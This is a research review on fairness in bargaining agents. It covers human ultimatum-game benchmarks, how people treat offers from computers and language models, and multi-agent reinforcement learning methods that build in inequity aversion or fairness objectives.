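An agent can match the average offer people make in the ultimatum game without behaving like them in any other respect. To be fair in a humanlike way, it must also match the spread of people's choices and how those choices change with the situation. The table lists a human result for each requirement and the participants who produced it.

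| What to reproduce | Human result | Who the people were |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of dictator giving | Average of 28%, with 36% giving nothing | Participants in many countries |
| Refusals at each offer | 88% at a tenth, 76% at a fifth, 57% at three tenths, 5% at half | Probably Dutch female students |
| Response to intentions | Refusals of 8/2 fall from 44% to 9% as the alternatives get worse | Students in Zurich |
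| Response to need | Offers from €10 rise from 30% to a richer player to 65% to a poorer one | Students and staff in Maastricht, with imaginary money |
| Response to stakes | Over a quarter of offers refused at a month's income, one in 24 at a year's | Villagers in Northeast India |
| Response to punishment | Average contributions of 18.0 tokens in Boston and 5.7 in Athens | Undergraduates |

The benchmark for need is the weakest, because it comes from a survey in which nobody could gain or lose money. Refusal rates also vary too much between populations for any one set of numbers in the table to serve as a standard for humans in general. The Dutch participants refused offers of a fifth of the sum 76% of the time, the Zurich students refused them 44% of the time at most, and the Tsimané refused no offers. An agent could match the pattern of fewer refusals as offers approach half and still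 badly misjudge how often the people it deals with refuse.

A designer also needs to measure how closely agents match people. *Learning and Evaluating Human-Like NPC Behaviors in Dynamic Games* (Chang, Maheswaran and colleagues, 2011) compared agents with undergraduates and staff at the University of Southern California. The participants played a repeated ultimatum game in groups, and in every round each player chose whom to make an offer to. The researchers calculated how far the agents' distributions of offers and refusals were from the human ones, with 0 meaning identical. They also measured how likely players were to make an offer to someone who had just made one to them, and how this reciprocity changed as the exchange went on.

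One agent drew its offers, refusals and choice of partner at random from the human data. It matched people almost perfectly on offers and refusals, scoring 0.008 on each (lower is closer), but scored 16.3 on reciprocity. Another agent adjusted its idea of a fair offer to its experience and favoured partners who had made it offers. It did worse on offers (0.57) and refusals (11.7) but better on reciprocity (4.2). Selfish agents scored about 33 on offers, 33 on refusals and 97 on reciprocity. The random agent would pass a test based on offers and refusals, the results that most experiments report, but a person who played with it for 20 rounds could find that being generous to it made no difference.

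## How people respond to machines that divide and bargain

The refusal rates in the last section come from games between people, so an agent that uses them to choose its offers assumes that people hold machines to the same standard. In early experiments, people were often more lenient towards computers, but some recent experiments with language models suggest the opposite. Most of this evidence helps an agent predict what people will accept, while some of it concerns how people think an agent should behave when it acts for somebody else.

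### The same offer from a person and from a computer

Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, had 19 people each respond to 20 offers while in a brain scanner. Ten offers supposedly came from people they had just met, and ten came from a computer. Each set had five even splits of $10, one offer of $3, two of $2 and two of $1.

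Participants accepted every even split. They refused offers of $2 and $1 significantly more often when they thought a person, rather than a computer, had made them. Unfair offers from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a brain region associated with anger and disgust, than the same offers from the computer. Sanfey and colleagues conclude that people react more emotionally to unfair offers from a person than from a computer.

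Later experiments disagree about the size of this difference:

| Experiment | Offers | Refused from a person | Refused from a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Money talks* | Half or a fifth of the sum | 34% | 18% |
| *There's Something about a Fair Split* | A fifth of the sum | 33.2% | 30.5% |
| *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* | Fair and unfair, with a passive third player | 48% | 47% |

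In a fourth experiment, *Gut feelings and the reaction to perceived inequity*, 51 participants also refused more offers from people than from computers. A first analysis suggested that the difference was specific to unfair offers, but a second, using a method better suited to yes-or-no decisions, did not confirm this.

Even where people are more lenient towards a computer, they still refuse some of its offers. The 28 participants in *Money talks* did so, although purely self-interested responders would have refused none. An agent designed to offer people a cent, on the assumption that nobody resents a machine, would still lose deals.

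### Who receives the computer's share

When an experiment replaces a human proposer with a computer, the offer no longer reveals a person's intentions, and there may also no longer be a person who profits from it. In the brain-scanner experiment, participants saw a picture of a computer instead of a partner's photograph, and Sanfey and colleagues do not mention anyone who would receive the computer's share.

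When a machine makes the offer and nobody keeps the rest of the money, neither inequity aversion nor reciprocity gives the responder a reason to refuse, because no one is better paid and no one has been unkind. The two models differ when a person keeps the rest. Inequity aversion then predicts as many refusals as in an ordinary game, while reciprocity predicts fewer, unless the responder blames that person for the machine's offer.

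*When social outcomes aren't fair* (Blount, 1995) found that people accepted lower shares from a random device than from a person. In *There's Something about a Fair Split*, either the proposer or a computer chose the offer, and the proposer apparently stood to gain in both cases. The refusal rate was less than three percentage points lower when the computer chose.

The available alternatives mattered about ten times as much. Averaged over both conditions, people refused an 8/2 offer 47.3% of the time when the alternative was an even split and 18.6% when the alternative was worse for them. An agent with a human principal should therefore expect people to ask what else it could have offered, much as they would with a person.

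A shopping or negotiating agent also differs from both a roulette wheel and an ownerless computer. Its principal chose to use it and may have told it to bargain hard, so the other side can reasonably attribute intentions to the principal. That principal may be a person or an institution. In *Social reward and nonsocial reward processing across the adult lifespan*, researchers told participants that a computer's winnings would return to the laboratory's funds, which is closer to bargaining with a company's chatbot than with a neighbour's assistant. An experiment in which agents made identical offers for a person and for an institution would show whether people care who profits.

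People may also treat a machine fairly when they do the dividing. In *sharing game fairness in resource allocation*, participants chose how to divide resources between themselves and an anonymous other. Equal division was the most common choice, and believing the other was a computer rather than a student made no difference to how participants divided. A computer has no use for money, so concern for the recipient does not explain this well. The participants may have been following a familiar rule.

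### What people think a language model should do

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked directly about agents that act on someone's behalf. They ran two preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and planned analyses published in advance. After exclusions, the samples included 1,153 people in the United Kingdom and 1,505 in the United States, and were designed to be representative of each country.

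They start from a simple model of norms. If a dictator keeps x and gives c, and the norm is to give c*, then

U = x − γ(c* − c)² if c is below c*, and U = x otherwise.

Gamma (γ) measures how much the dictator minds giving less than the norm, c*. If the sum to be divided is 1, the dictator's best gift is c* − 1/(2γ), provided that is positive. For example, a dictator with γ = 2 who recognises a norm of one half gives a quarter. If people applied a different norm to language models, c* would change.

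Niszczota and Antoniou measured norms by asking participants to rate how socially appropriate an action is, on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Participants could win a bonus by matching the most common answer in their group, so the ratings measure what people believe others approve of. The researchers converted the ratings to numbers from −1 to 1, with neighboring points on the scale two thirds apart.

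The British participants rated all 11 ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds in a dictator game. For half of the participants, the dictator was a person, and for the rest it was a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. The American participants rated how appropriate it was to refuse each offer from 0 to 10 in an ultimatum game. One group judged a game between two people, another a game with a language model as proposer, and a third a game with a language model as responder.

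The table shows how the average rating changed when a language model replaced a person in each role. Negative numbers mean people considered the action less appropriate.

| Amount for the other player | Model divides as dictator | Person refuses a model's offer | Model refuses a person's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.100 | −0.086 | −0.106 |
| 2 | −0.171 | −0.036 | −0.088 |
| 4 | −0.209 | 0.082 | 0.015 |
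| 5 | −0.196 | 0.064 | 0.055 |
| 6 | −0.124 | 0.118 | 0.047 |
| 8 | −0.063 | 0.150 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.074 | 0.169 | −0.008 |

In a dictator game, people rated an even split the most appropriate division on average whether a person or a model made it, so the norm was the same for both. But they rated every division that gave the recipient £7 or less as less appropriate when a model made it. The largest difference was just under a third of a step on the rating scale.

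Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people particularly dislike ungenerous decisions by machines. In support of this, ratings fell more for divisions that favoured the dictator than for those that favoured the recipient when the dictator was a model, and nearly twice as many people gave their highest rating to handing over the whole £10. However, the rating for an even split, which is not ungenerous, fell by almost as much as the rating for any other division. People probably also disapprove of the decision to delegate, and choosing a fairer division would not remove that disapproval.

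*The model as proposer.* People considered it more appropriate to refuse offers of 6 or more out of 10 when a model made them than when a person did, but the difference was not significant for low offers. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that an overly generous model seems unfair to its principal, who would keep only 2 after an offer of 8. People may also suspect that such an offer is a mistake.

The dictator results fit this explanation less well. The British participants did not object significantly more when a model gave away £8, £9 or £10 than when a person did, although such gifts cost the principal just as much. The two experiments differ in country, game and question, and any of these could explain the discrepancy.

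When a model was the responder, people on average considered its refusals about as appropriate as a person's. None of the individual differences was significant after correction for 11 comparisons, though the estimates for the lowest offers lean towards disapproval. The public therefore seems broadly to accept an agent that refuses poor offers on its principal's behalf, which is the most defensible kind of fairness in the argument for responders.

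These ratings come from onlookers who had neither delegated a decision nor received an offer. They come closer than refusal rates to showing what people want from delegates, but someone delegating a decision about their own money may judge differently. The participants also came from two rich Western countries.

### Playing against language models

People's behavior toward language models does not match these norms exactly. Niszczota and Antoniou describe two experiments from 2025. Dvorak and colleagues found that people demanded a higher minimum share in the ultimatum game when a language model made the offer. Borthakur and colleagues found that people refused low offers more often when they came from an AI than when they came from a person, but refused high offers less often. Participants also reported more negative emotions after unfair offers from the AI.

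Both results are the opposite of the leniency that Sanfey and colleagues observed. The high-offer result also conflicts with the American ratings, in which refusing a generous offer became more acceptable when a model made the offer. Niszczota and Antoniou point out that Borthakur and colleagues measured decisions in a repeated game, whereas their own study asked about norms in a single game. A person can also gladly accept a generous offer while thinking that nobody would blame them for refusing it.

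Higher expectations may explain why people have become harsher. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) reported that people expect language models to be rational and cooperative in strategic games. *Expect the Worst!* found that responders refuse more unfair offers from groups of people they expect to be generous. By the same reasoning, a low offer from a supposedly cooperative assistant would disappoint them more than one from a computer in 2003, when they expected little of it. No experiment described here varies these expectations while keeping the machine the same, so this explanation remains a guess.

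If it is right, acceptance thresholds will shift as people's opinion of AI changes. A fixed correction to thresholds from games between people would not be enough, so an agent would need recent data on how people respond to agents of its kind.

### How people trade, and how machines trade

Real bargaining often involves goods that each side values differently. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026; first released September 2025) compared people with two kinds of machine in such a setting. The 216 human participants played in groups of three, and each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour.

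Players took turns proposing exchanges, such as four green chips for three red ones. The other two decided at the same time whether to accept, and if both did, one of them was picked at random to make the trade. After nine proposals, each player's score was the increase in the value of their chips. Human players were paid based on one of the two games they played.

The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents, which are programs that update probability estimates as evidence arrives. People, language models and Bayesian agents each bargained only with their own kind, so the results cannot show how people would respond to either type of machine.

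The table covers the three-colour version. It compares each group's total gain with the largest total possible without making anyone worse off. The language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024.

| Group | Share of the largest possible gain | Chips offered per chip requested, accepted proposals | Same ratio, unsuccessful proposals | Proposer's average gain when accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
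| People | 59% | 1.04 | 0.84 | $1.21 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 1.77 | 0.92 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 1.39 | 1.08 | $0.33 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | 0.94 | 0.78 | $3.17 |

Groups of GPT-4o agents and groups of people gained similar totals in different ways. People typically proposed to swap equal numbers of chips. GPT-4o offered many chips in return for few, and the other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave and were often refused, but they made so much from successful trades that their groups gained the most.

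Qian and colleagues interpret the equal exchanges as a fairness norm. In a survey after the game, 56 responses described a collaborative strategy, and 112 described maximising profit. But swapping equal numbers of chips can produce unequal gains. Suppose two players both value green chips at 50 cents, but one values red chips at 90 cents and the other at 40 cents. If the first player swaps five green chips for five of the second's red ones, the first gains $2 and the second gains 50 cents. Since players could see only the numbers of chips, an equal swap may have been the only kind of fairness they could check. Roth and Malouf's pairs were in a similar position when they knew only their own prizes, and they divided the lottery tickets equally.

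The Bayesian agents' success depends heavily on their partners. For every possible trade, an agent multiplies its gain by its estimate of the chance that somebody will accept. It assumes that others accept any trade that benefits them, so when they refuse, it rules out every valuation under which the trade would have benefited them. This assumption is correct for other Bayesian agents. But if a person refused a profitable trade because it was lopsided, the agent would wrongly conclude that the person valued the chips differently, and it might never discover the real objection.

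GPT-4o has the opposite weakness. It gives chips away so readily that a partner who noticed could keep asking for more. Qian and colleagues expect that people who bargain with such agents may become more aggressive, and that dealing repeatedly with highly extractive agents could erode people's fairness norms. Either change would make today's human data a poor guide to how people behave later.

### An agent that learned what people accept

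*Learning Social Preferences in Games* (Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2004) describes a much older experiment that did pair people with machines. It remains one of the clearest tests of how much predicting fairness helps. The experiment used a board game called Colored Trails, in which players need tiles of the right colours to move towards a goal. Reaching the goal earns 100 points and each leftover tile earns 5, while a player who stops short loses 10 points per remaining square. One player proposes an exchange of tiles, and if the other rejects it, both keep the tiles they had.

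The researchers first recorded 192 games among 32 people. From these they estimated how four features of a proposal affected the responder's decision:

- the responder's own gain;
- the total gain of both players;
- the responder's lead over the proposer in final score;
- the responder's lead over the proposer in points gained from the trade.

A weighted sum of these features gives a utility u, with 0 meaning indifference, and the responder accepts with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u)). At u = 2, for example, the probability is 88%. The researchers fitted the model with one, two and three types of responder. The third type had a negligible probability, so they used the version with two. Both types gave the most weight to the total gain. About a third of responders gave the next most weight to their lead in final score, and the rest to their lead in points gained from the trade.

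The agent then proposed whichever exchange had the highest expected score for itself:

P(accept) × score with the trade + (1 − P(accept)) × score without it.

The agent used the selfish calculation from the first section, with acceptance probabilities learned from data, and placed no value on the other player's result.

Ten new people then played with this agent, two rival programs and one another over 21 game positions. One rival, the Nash equilibrium agent, proposed the best trade for itself that did not leave the responder worse off. The other, the Nash bargaining agent, proposed the Nash bargaining solution. Participants believed all their partners were human.

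| Proposer | Total score | Accepted | Refused | No offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on human data | 2,880 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| People | 2,440 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Nash bargaining agent | 2,400 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| Nash equilibrium agent | 2,100 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

The trained agent scored 37% more than the Nash equilibrium agent, a statistically significant difference. It also scored 20% more than the Nash bargaining agent, but Gal and colleagues report no test of that difference, and the sample is too small to be confident about it.

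One position shows where the difference came from. Without a trade, the proposer would score 75 and the responder 150. The Nash equilibrium agent proposed a trade that would have raised these scores to 180 and 155, but the responder refused the 5-point gain. The trained agent and the human proposer both proposed a trade that gave each player 170, and the responder accepted. The Nash bargaining agent's proposal would have given the proposer 150 and the responder 190.

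The trained agent's offer was better for the proposer and worse for the responder than the Nash bargaining agent's. The trained agent gave up only as much as was worthwhile according to its model. An agent with a preference for equality might also have chosen 170 each, but it would have done so even if the responder had been willing to accept less.

In another position, the trained agent was behind 45 to 170 and asked the other player for a trade that would lead to scores of 70 for itself and 150 for the other player. The responder agreed despite losing 20 points. The agent had seen only one example of such altruism in its training data, but it made this kind of request four times, and people consistently agreed. Neither Nash agent could make such a request, because both proposed only trades that left the responder no worse off.

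The agent did these favours because they raised its expected score, though they could also be reasonable, since they went to the player who was far behind. The experiment supports the 2008 argument that agents need to understand human fairness to achieve their goals, but it also shows that an agent can use that understanding to find out whose generosity it can exploit.

Participants thought they were playing against people, so the result reflects their reactions to the terms of the offers, not to machines. If they had known the truth, they might have refused more offers or fewer, and perhaps done fewer favours.

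### One deal and many

Most of these experiments removed the usual reasons to care how a bargaining partner will behave later. Sanfey and colleagues told participants that no partner would learn how they had treated the others. Gal and colleagues never paired two people more than once in the same roles, and Qian and colleagues kept their players anonymous. These designs make refusals easier to interpret, because a responder cannot refuse one offer to get a better one later.

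In a lasting relationship, the same refusal can be profitable. Suppose that refusing $20 today persuades a supplier's agent to offer $30 instead of $20 in each later deal. After three more deals, the customer is $10 ahead. Even a selfish customer would refuse, so the refusal is weak evidence that the customer cares about fairness. But a customer who depends on the supplier may accept unfair terms for fear of losing the relationship. Refusal rates from single games could therefore underestimate or overestimate how often people would refuse offers from an agent they deal with every week.

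A single game also cannot show whether people come to trust an agent, whether they leave after accepting a deal they resent, or how quickly they learn to exploit an agent that always concedes. Machines add a complication because their makers may use one person's behavior to shape how the machine later treats thousands of others.

People seem to act differently when they know their choices will train an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, told some ultimatum game players that their choices would train an AI to make offers. These players refused more unfair offers than others did, even when they would not benefit from the training themselves. They continued to do so in a later session, when their choices no longer trained an AI.

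If an agent learns acceptance thresholds from people who know they are teaching it, the data will overstate how often they would refuse the same offers in an ordinary game. An agent that uses the data for prediction will therefore offer more than it needs to. But people made the additional refusals to make an AI fairer, paying to do so and sometimes for the sake of strangers, so these refusals are evidence about how people want machines to behave, which ordinary refusal rates do not provide.

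### When a machine divides among a group

In *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents* (Santos, Pacheco and colleagues, 2019), people recruited online played an ultimatum game in which one proposer made an offer to four or nine responders, who would share it equally. In one version a single acceptance was enough, and in the other every responder had to accept. If all players were selfish, the proposer would make the lowest possible offer in both versions, but people behaved more fairly when every responder had to accept.

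Self-interest could also explain higher offers under this rule. If each of four responders has a 20% chance of refusing an offer, independently of the others, the chance that all four accept is 41%, while the chance that at least one accepts is 99.8%. An agent that proposes a division to a committee therefore needs to know the voting rule as well as the lowest offer each member would accept. The players in this experiment were all people, so it is still unknown whether they would demand the same from a machine.

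People who share a stock of resources may have no vote on how it is divided, but they can still withhold cooperation. Koster and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*. In their game, an allocator repeatedly distributes resources from a common pool. Each player decides how much of their share to return, and whatever they return earns interest for the pool. If too many players keep what they receive, the pool runs out.

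An example shows why the allocator's rule matters. Suppose the pool contains 100, four players receive 25 each, and whatever they return grows by half. If one player keeps everything and the others return everything, the pool grows to 112.5, but if two keep everything, it falls to 75. Giving the next 75 only to the two who returned their shares would bring the pool back to 112.5 if they again returned everything, but the other two would receive nothing and so have no chance to start cooperating.

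Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate human players, then used these simulated players to train an allocator to maximise the players' total return. The resulting rule was more generous when the pool was fuller. It gave less to players who returned little, but only temporarily, so they could earn their way back. With real people, it sustained contributions better than the simpler rules the researchers compared it with, and produced a larger and more equally distributed surplus.

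The allocator produced this equality although its objective was only to maximize the total. Equality and a high total partly coincide in this game because a player who receives nothing has nothing to return. The two goals may diverge when some people can contribute much more than others, or when someone in need cannot contribute at all. An allocator for those settings would need an explicit rule about the worst-off.

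The trained rule was a neural network, which players could not inspect. After studying what it did, the researchers wrote a similar rule that they could explain to the players, who preferred it to the original.

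## Simulations of learning agents with fairness preferences

Koster and colleagues' allocator divided resources among players but was not a player itself. Other researchers have trained agents as players, giving them fairness preferences to find out how those preferences change what the agents learn. These simulations show the effect of a preference in a particular game, but not whether people have that preference.

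Most of these agents use reinforcement learning. An agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. To build in a fairness preference, the designer uses a formula such as Fehr and Schmidt's to convert every player's payoff from the game into a utility for each agent. The agent then learns from its utility instead of its payoff.

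### Learning to divide 100 units

In the companion paper to their 2008 argument, de Jong and colleagues applied this method to the ultimatum game and the Nash demand game. Each learner was a continuous-action learning automaton, a simple program that learns a single number, in this case how much to claim. It stores a central claim m and a spread s. In each round it tests m and a random claim x, drawn from a bell curve around m, and compares their utilities, u(m) and u(x). It then changes m by

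0.05 × [u(x) − u(m)]/s × (x − m)/s.

If the higher of the two claims did better, m rises; otherwise, it falls. The spread tends to shrink over time, so the claims settle.

The players divided 100 units, and all had an alpha of 0.6 and, in most experiments, a beta of 0.3. In the two-player ultimatum game, the proposer began with m = 50 and s = 5. Suppose it tests a claim of 55. The responder would get 45, so the claim is worth 55 − 0.3 × 10 = 52 to the proposer, compared with 50 for an even split. The formula raises m by 0.02. Many such steps raise m to 72.7, where the responder's utility reaches zero. If the proposer claims any more, the responder refuses and both get nothing.

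The ultimatum game with more than two players is the version described earlier, in which players take portions one after another. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds each. The last column gives the percentage of runs in which the agents found an acceptable division and kept to it.

| Game | Players | Smallest acceptable share | Average result | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
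| Ultimatum | 2 | 27.3 | 72.3/27.7 | 100% |
| Ultimatum, altered learning rule | 3 | 15.8 | 41/41/18 | 100% |
| Ultimatum, altered learning rule | 10 | 4.0 | 10.5 each, 6.7 for the last player | 100% |
| Demand | 2 | 27.3 | 46.5/46.6 | 0% |
| Demand, altered learning rule | 2 | 27.3 | 48.2/48.2 | 100% |
| Demand, altered learning rule | 10 | 4.0 | 9.8 each | 100% |

The two-player ultimatum result is very close to the predicted 72.7/27.3. But the model makes the same prediction for any beta below 0.5, including zero, so a selfish proposer should learn to make the same offer. The responder followed a fixed rule for refusals and did not learn. The proposer therefore learned to predict refusals, and its own preference for fairness made no difference. The preference did matter in another version, where beta was 0.7 and the responder could not refuse, and the proposer kept only 50.1 units on average.

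In the three-player game, the first player could have kept at least 64 units without provoking a refusal, but the first two players got 41 each. They began with equal claims and raised them at similar speeds until the last player was close to refusing. After that, neither could take more unless the other took less. De Jong and colleagues consider this result more human because few people exploit others as fully as they could. However, each agent stopped because the other's claim limited its own, not because it was reluctant to exploit anyone.

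### How much did these agents learn about fairness?

The demand game results depend on two changes to the learning rule, which the researchers also used in ultimatum games with three or more players. The first limits how much m can change in one round. Near the point of refusal, a slightly higher claim can turn a good result into nothing, and the original rule sometimes responded by moving m to around −1,000,000. The second makes an agent treat the lower of the two claims it tests as the better one when both earn nothing, so it asks for less next time. This is a sensible way to rescue a failed negotiation, but the designers built the concession into the rule, so the agents did not learn it.

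The agents also started from an equal split, with identical learning rules and identical preferences that the researchers had set by hand. Two such agents have little reason to move far from that split.

In the experiment's favour, De Jong and colleagues repeated it from random starting divisions that all players would accept, and report no significant difference. The preferences also pull the players towards equality. If some of the 100 units are unclaimed, claiming one more is worth 1.6 to the player who is behind and 0.7 to the player who is ahead, so the player behind has a stronger incentive to raise their claim. But the researchers report no selfish version, with alpha and beta at zero, which they would have needed to measure how much this pull contributed. The even splits are therefore weak evidence that the agents learned fairness.

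The agents also needed to begin with an acceptable deal, which real negotiators usually don't have at the start. If their first claims failed, the agents had nothing to learn from under the original rule, and they all learned to claim zero under the altered rule.

With 100 players, the agents kept an acceptable division in only 81% of ultimatum runs and about half of demand game runs. With the learning rate and the minimum spread cut to a tenth of their previous values, they kept one in all 200 further runs of each game. Even then, the last player in the ultimatum game received 2.2 units while the others got about 1, although that player would have accepted 0.4. The theory instead predicts that the last player does worst.

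De Jong and colleagues describe the results as "human" because they match a model that fits human data reasonably well. However, the results don't closely match how people actually behave. The agents' offer of 27.7% is well below the human average of about 40%, and the Dutch participants described earlier refused offers of 30% more than half of the time. Identical agents also cannot reproduce the differences between people.

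### Guilt and envy over time

In the games above, players make one choice per round and receive their payoffs together. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, moved inequity aversion to small video-game worlds, where five agents walk around a grid and see only the area near them. Each apple they collect is worth 1. Two of these worlds have become standard tests:

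- **Cleanup** is a public goods problem. Waste builds up in a river and stops apples from growing in a separate field. Somebody has to leave the field to clean the river, which earns nothing.
- **Harvest** is a common-pool resource. The chance that an apple regrows in a given step is 5% if at least three others are nearby, 2% if there are two, 0.5% if there is one, and zero if there are none. Agents that strip an area bare destroy it permanently.

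In both worlds, an agent can pay 1 to fine another agent 50.

The agents collect apples at different moments, so comparing payoffs step by step would make every agent look ahead whenever it ate and behind whenever another did. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade over time:

new total = r × old total + apples just collected,

where r is below 1. If r is 0.9, for example, an apple still counts for 0.35 ten steps later. The Fehr-Schmidt formula then subtracts alpha and beta penalties based on these totals from the agent's latest reward.

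The researchers tested the penalty for being ahead, which they call guilt, separately from the penalty for being behind, which they call envy. Their best results came with an alpha of 5 and a beta of 0.05. This beta has a stronger effect than its size suggests, because the running total counts each apple repeatedly. With r = 0.9, each apple adds about 10 to the totals over time, so an agent that stays ahead loses about half an apple's worth of utility for each extra apple. Even without this adjustment, the alpha is higher than any that Fehr and Schmidt assumed for people.

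In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents collected far more apples than selfish learners did, with two of the five consistently cleaning large amounts of waste. Envy did not help, because fining a free rider does not make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, envy helped much more than guilt, which helped only slightly. A single envious agent among five could keep the apples growing by fining those who took too many. But every fine reduced the group's reward by the equivalent of 51 apples, which cancelled much of the gain. The students in Ostrom's experiments had a similar problem when they could fine each other but not talk.

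Fairness preferences helped partly because their penalties came early. Overharvesting rewards an agent immediately but does its damage much later, so a learner struggles to connect the two. A penalty for inequality arrives while the agent is getting more than the others. When the researchers delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared. The agents may therefore have gained more from the early warning than from equality itself, and another well-timed signal might have worked as well.

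A calculation in the paper also shows why guilt depends on company. Suppose a free rider earns F in the short term and a cooperator earns C, which is less. If a share p of the group cooperates, the free rider is ahead of the group average by (F − C) × p. With a guilt weight of g, free riding is then worth

F − g × (F − C) × p,

which is less than C only if g × p is greater than 1. With g = 2, more than half of the group must already be cooperating. A lone guilty agent among free riders is not ahead of anyone, so its guilt has no effect.

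The researchers also built versions of the dictator game. In one, an agent could press a button that sent its remaining apples to another agent. Selfish learners did not press it, but guilty agents did, although they could only lose apples by doing so. This is better evidence of a preference than an ultimatum offer, because the other agent could not refuse. In another version, envious agents destroyed a richer agent's apples without gaining any themselves. Some of Charness and Rabin's participants made a similar choice.

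Hughes and colleagues list a further weakness, which is that their agents react to past payoffs and do not predict future ones. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, therefore applied a fairness formula to the rewards that follow each action. For two agents, it is

utility = [w × own^ρ + (1 − w) × other^ρ]^(1/ρ),

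where w is the weight on the agent's own return. The lower ρ (rho) is, the more the formula favours equal returns. With w = ½ and ρ = 1, returns of 10 and 2 are worth 6, which is better than 5 each. With ρ = −1, they are worth 3.3, so 5 each is better. Agents trained on this utility achieved higher and more equal returns in Cleanup and Harvest than inequity-averse or selfish agents. Wei and colleagues conclude that altruism made agents contribute, while the preference for equality made them share the work.

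### Agents with unequal opportunities

In these early worlds, all agents had the same abilities and earned the same for each apple, so unequal payoffs usually meant that some were free riding. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) instead used a version of Harvest in which five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. Agents could also use a beam to remove others from the game for 25 steps.

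Inequity aversion failed badly. Agents with low rewards fell behind even when nobody did anything wrong, and the resulting penalties led them to stop moving while the others took all the apples. The researchers also tested agents with a "social value orientation", which penalised them when the ratio between others' average reward and their own differed from a target. With equality as the target, low-reward agents singled out and removed high-reward ones because this narrowed the gap. Their behaviour resembled that of the people in Athens who punished contributors, although the motives may differ.

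Demir and colleagues' main remedy is to rescale each agent's running total before comparing it with others:

(current total − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far).

An agent that is doing as well as it ever has scores 1, whatever it earns per apple. The researchers also let designers give heavier fairness weights to agents with more influence, and had agents pass on information about others when they met, so no agent needed to see everyone's rewards. With these changes, both types of agent cooperated in Harvest and attacked each other less.

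Like priority awareness, the rescaling adjusts payoffs before comparing them. But priority awareness can give more to those in need, while under this method some agents need less to be content because they have never had much. If every agent collects the same number of apples, the high-reward agents still earn three times as much, and this can count as perfectly fair under the formula. That is reasonable if the difference reflects the value of their work, but if it reflects an arbitrary advantage, the disadvantaged agents learn to accept it.

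### What fairness costs

Recent research increasingly puts fairness into the objective of training instead of each agent's feelings about its payoff. This suits a designer who controls all the agents, and it turns fairness into a rule in the sense used here. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train every agent to maximise the same sum. An agent with expected return V contributes

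V^(1 − q)/(1 − q), or log V if q = 1.

They call q alpha, but it is unrelated to the alpha in inequity aversion. A small constant keeps all returns positive. Without that constant, the formula includes three rules described earlier as special cases. It is the utilitarian rule when q = 0. When q = 1, it maximises the product of the returns, as the Nash solution does if the disagreement point is zero. As q grows, it approaches the egalitarian rule.

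In the earlier example of two agents sharing computer time, moving from the utilitarian rule to the egalitarian one reduces the total payoff by a third. Setting q = 2 gives A 41% of the time and a total payoff of 70.7, which falls between the Nash and egalitarian solutions.

During training, the method divides the weight on each agent's improvement by that agent's expected return raised to the power q. With q = 1, a gain for an agent that expects 10 counts four times as much as the same gain for an agent that expects 40. Xu and colleagues report that, in versions of Cleanup and Harvest, their algorithms achieved both fairer results and a higher total than similar algorithms trained to maximise the total. A perfect learner trained on the total would have reached the highest possible total, so the algorithms trained on it must have fallen short. Fairness seems to have helped the agents find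 a good solution, but this does not mean that the best fair solution has a higher total than the best unfair one.

*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another objective, which ranks the agents by return and gives the worst-off the most weight. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), each agent maximises the logarithm of its own return plus a fraction of the logarithms of everyone else's. Fairness is again a preference here, and the fraction sets its strength. *The Optimization Trilemma* (2026) cites earlier work in which maximising the product of returns slowed learning.

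*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) compares several methods, including its own, FCGrad. In each training step, FCGrad calculates one change to an agent's behaviour that would improve the agent's own return and another that would improve the group's average return. If the two changes conflict, the agent uses the one that improves the lower return, without the part that would harm the other return. If the steps are small enough, an agent's own update never lowers its expected return, so the agent does not have to make the sacrifices that define inequity aversion.

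The table shows the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all returns are equal. The Coins world had two agents, and the other worlds had four agents, some of which started closer to the apples.

| What the agents learned from | Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own return | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Group's return | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Inequity-averse utility | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
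| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

In Cleanup, when agents were trained on the group's return, one agent mostly cleaned while another took most of the apples. Agents trained with FCGrad earned a similar average return and shared it more evenly.

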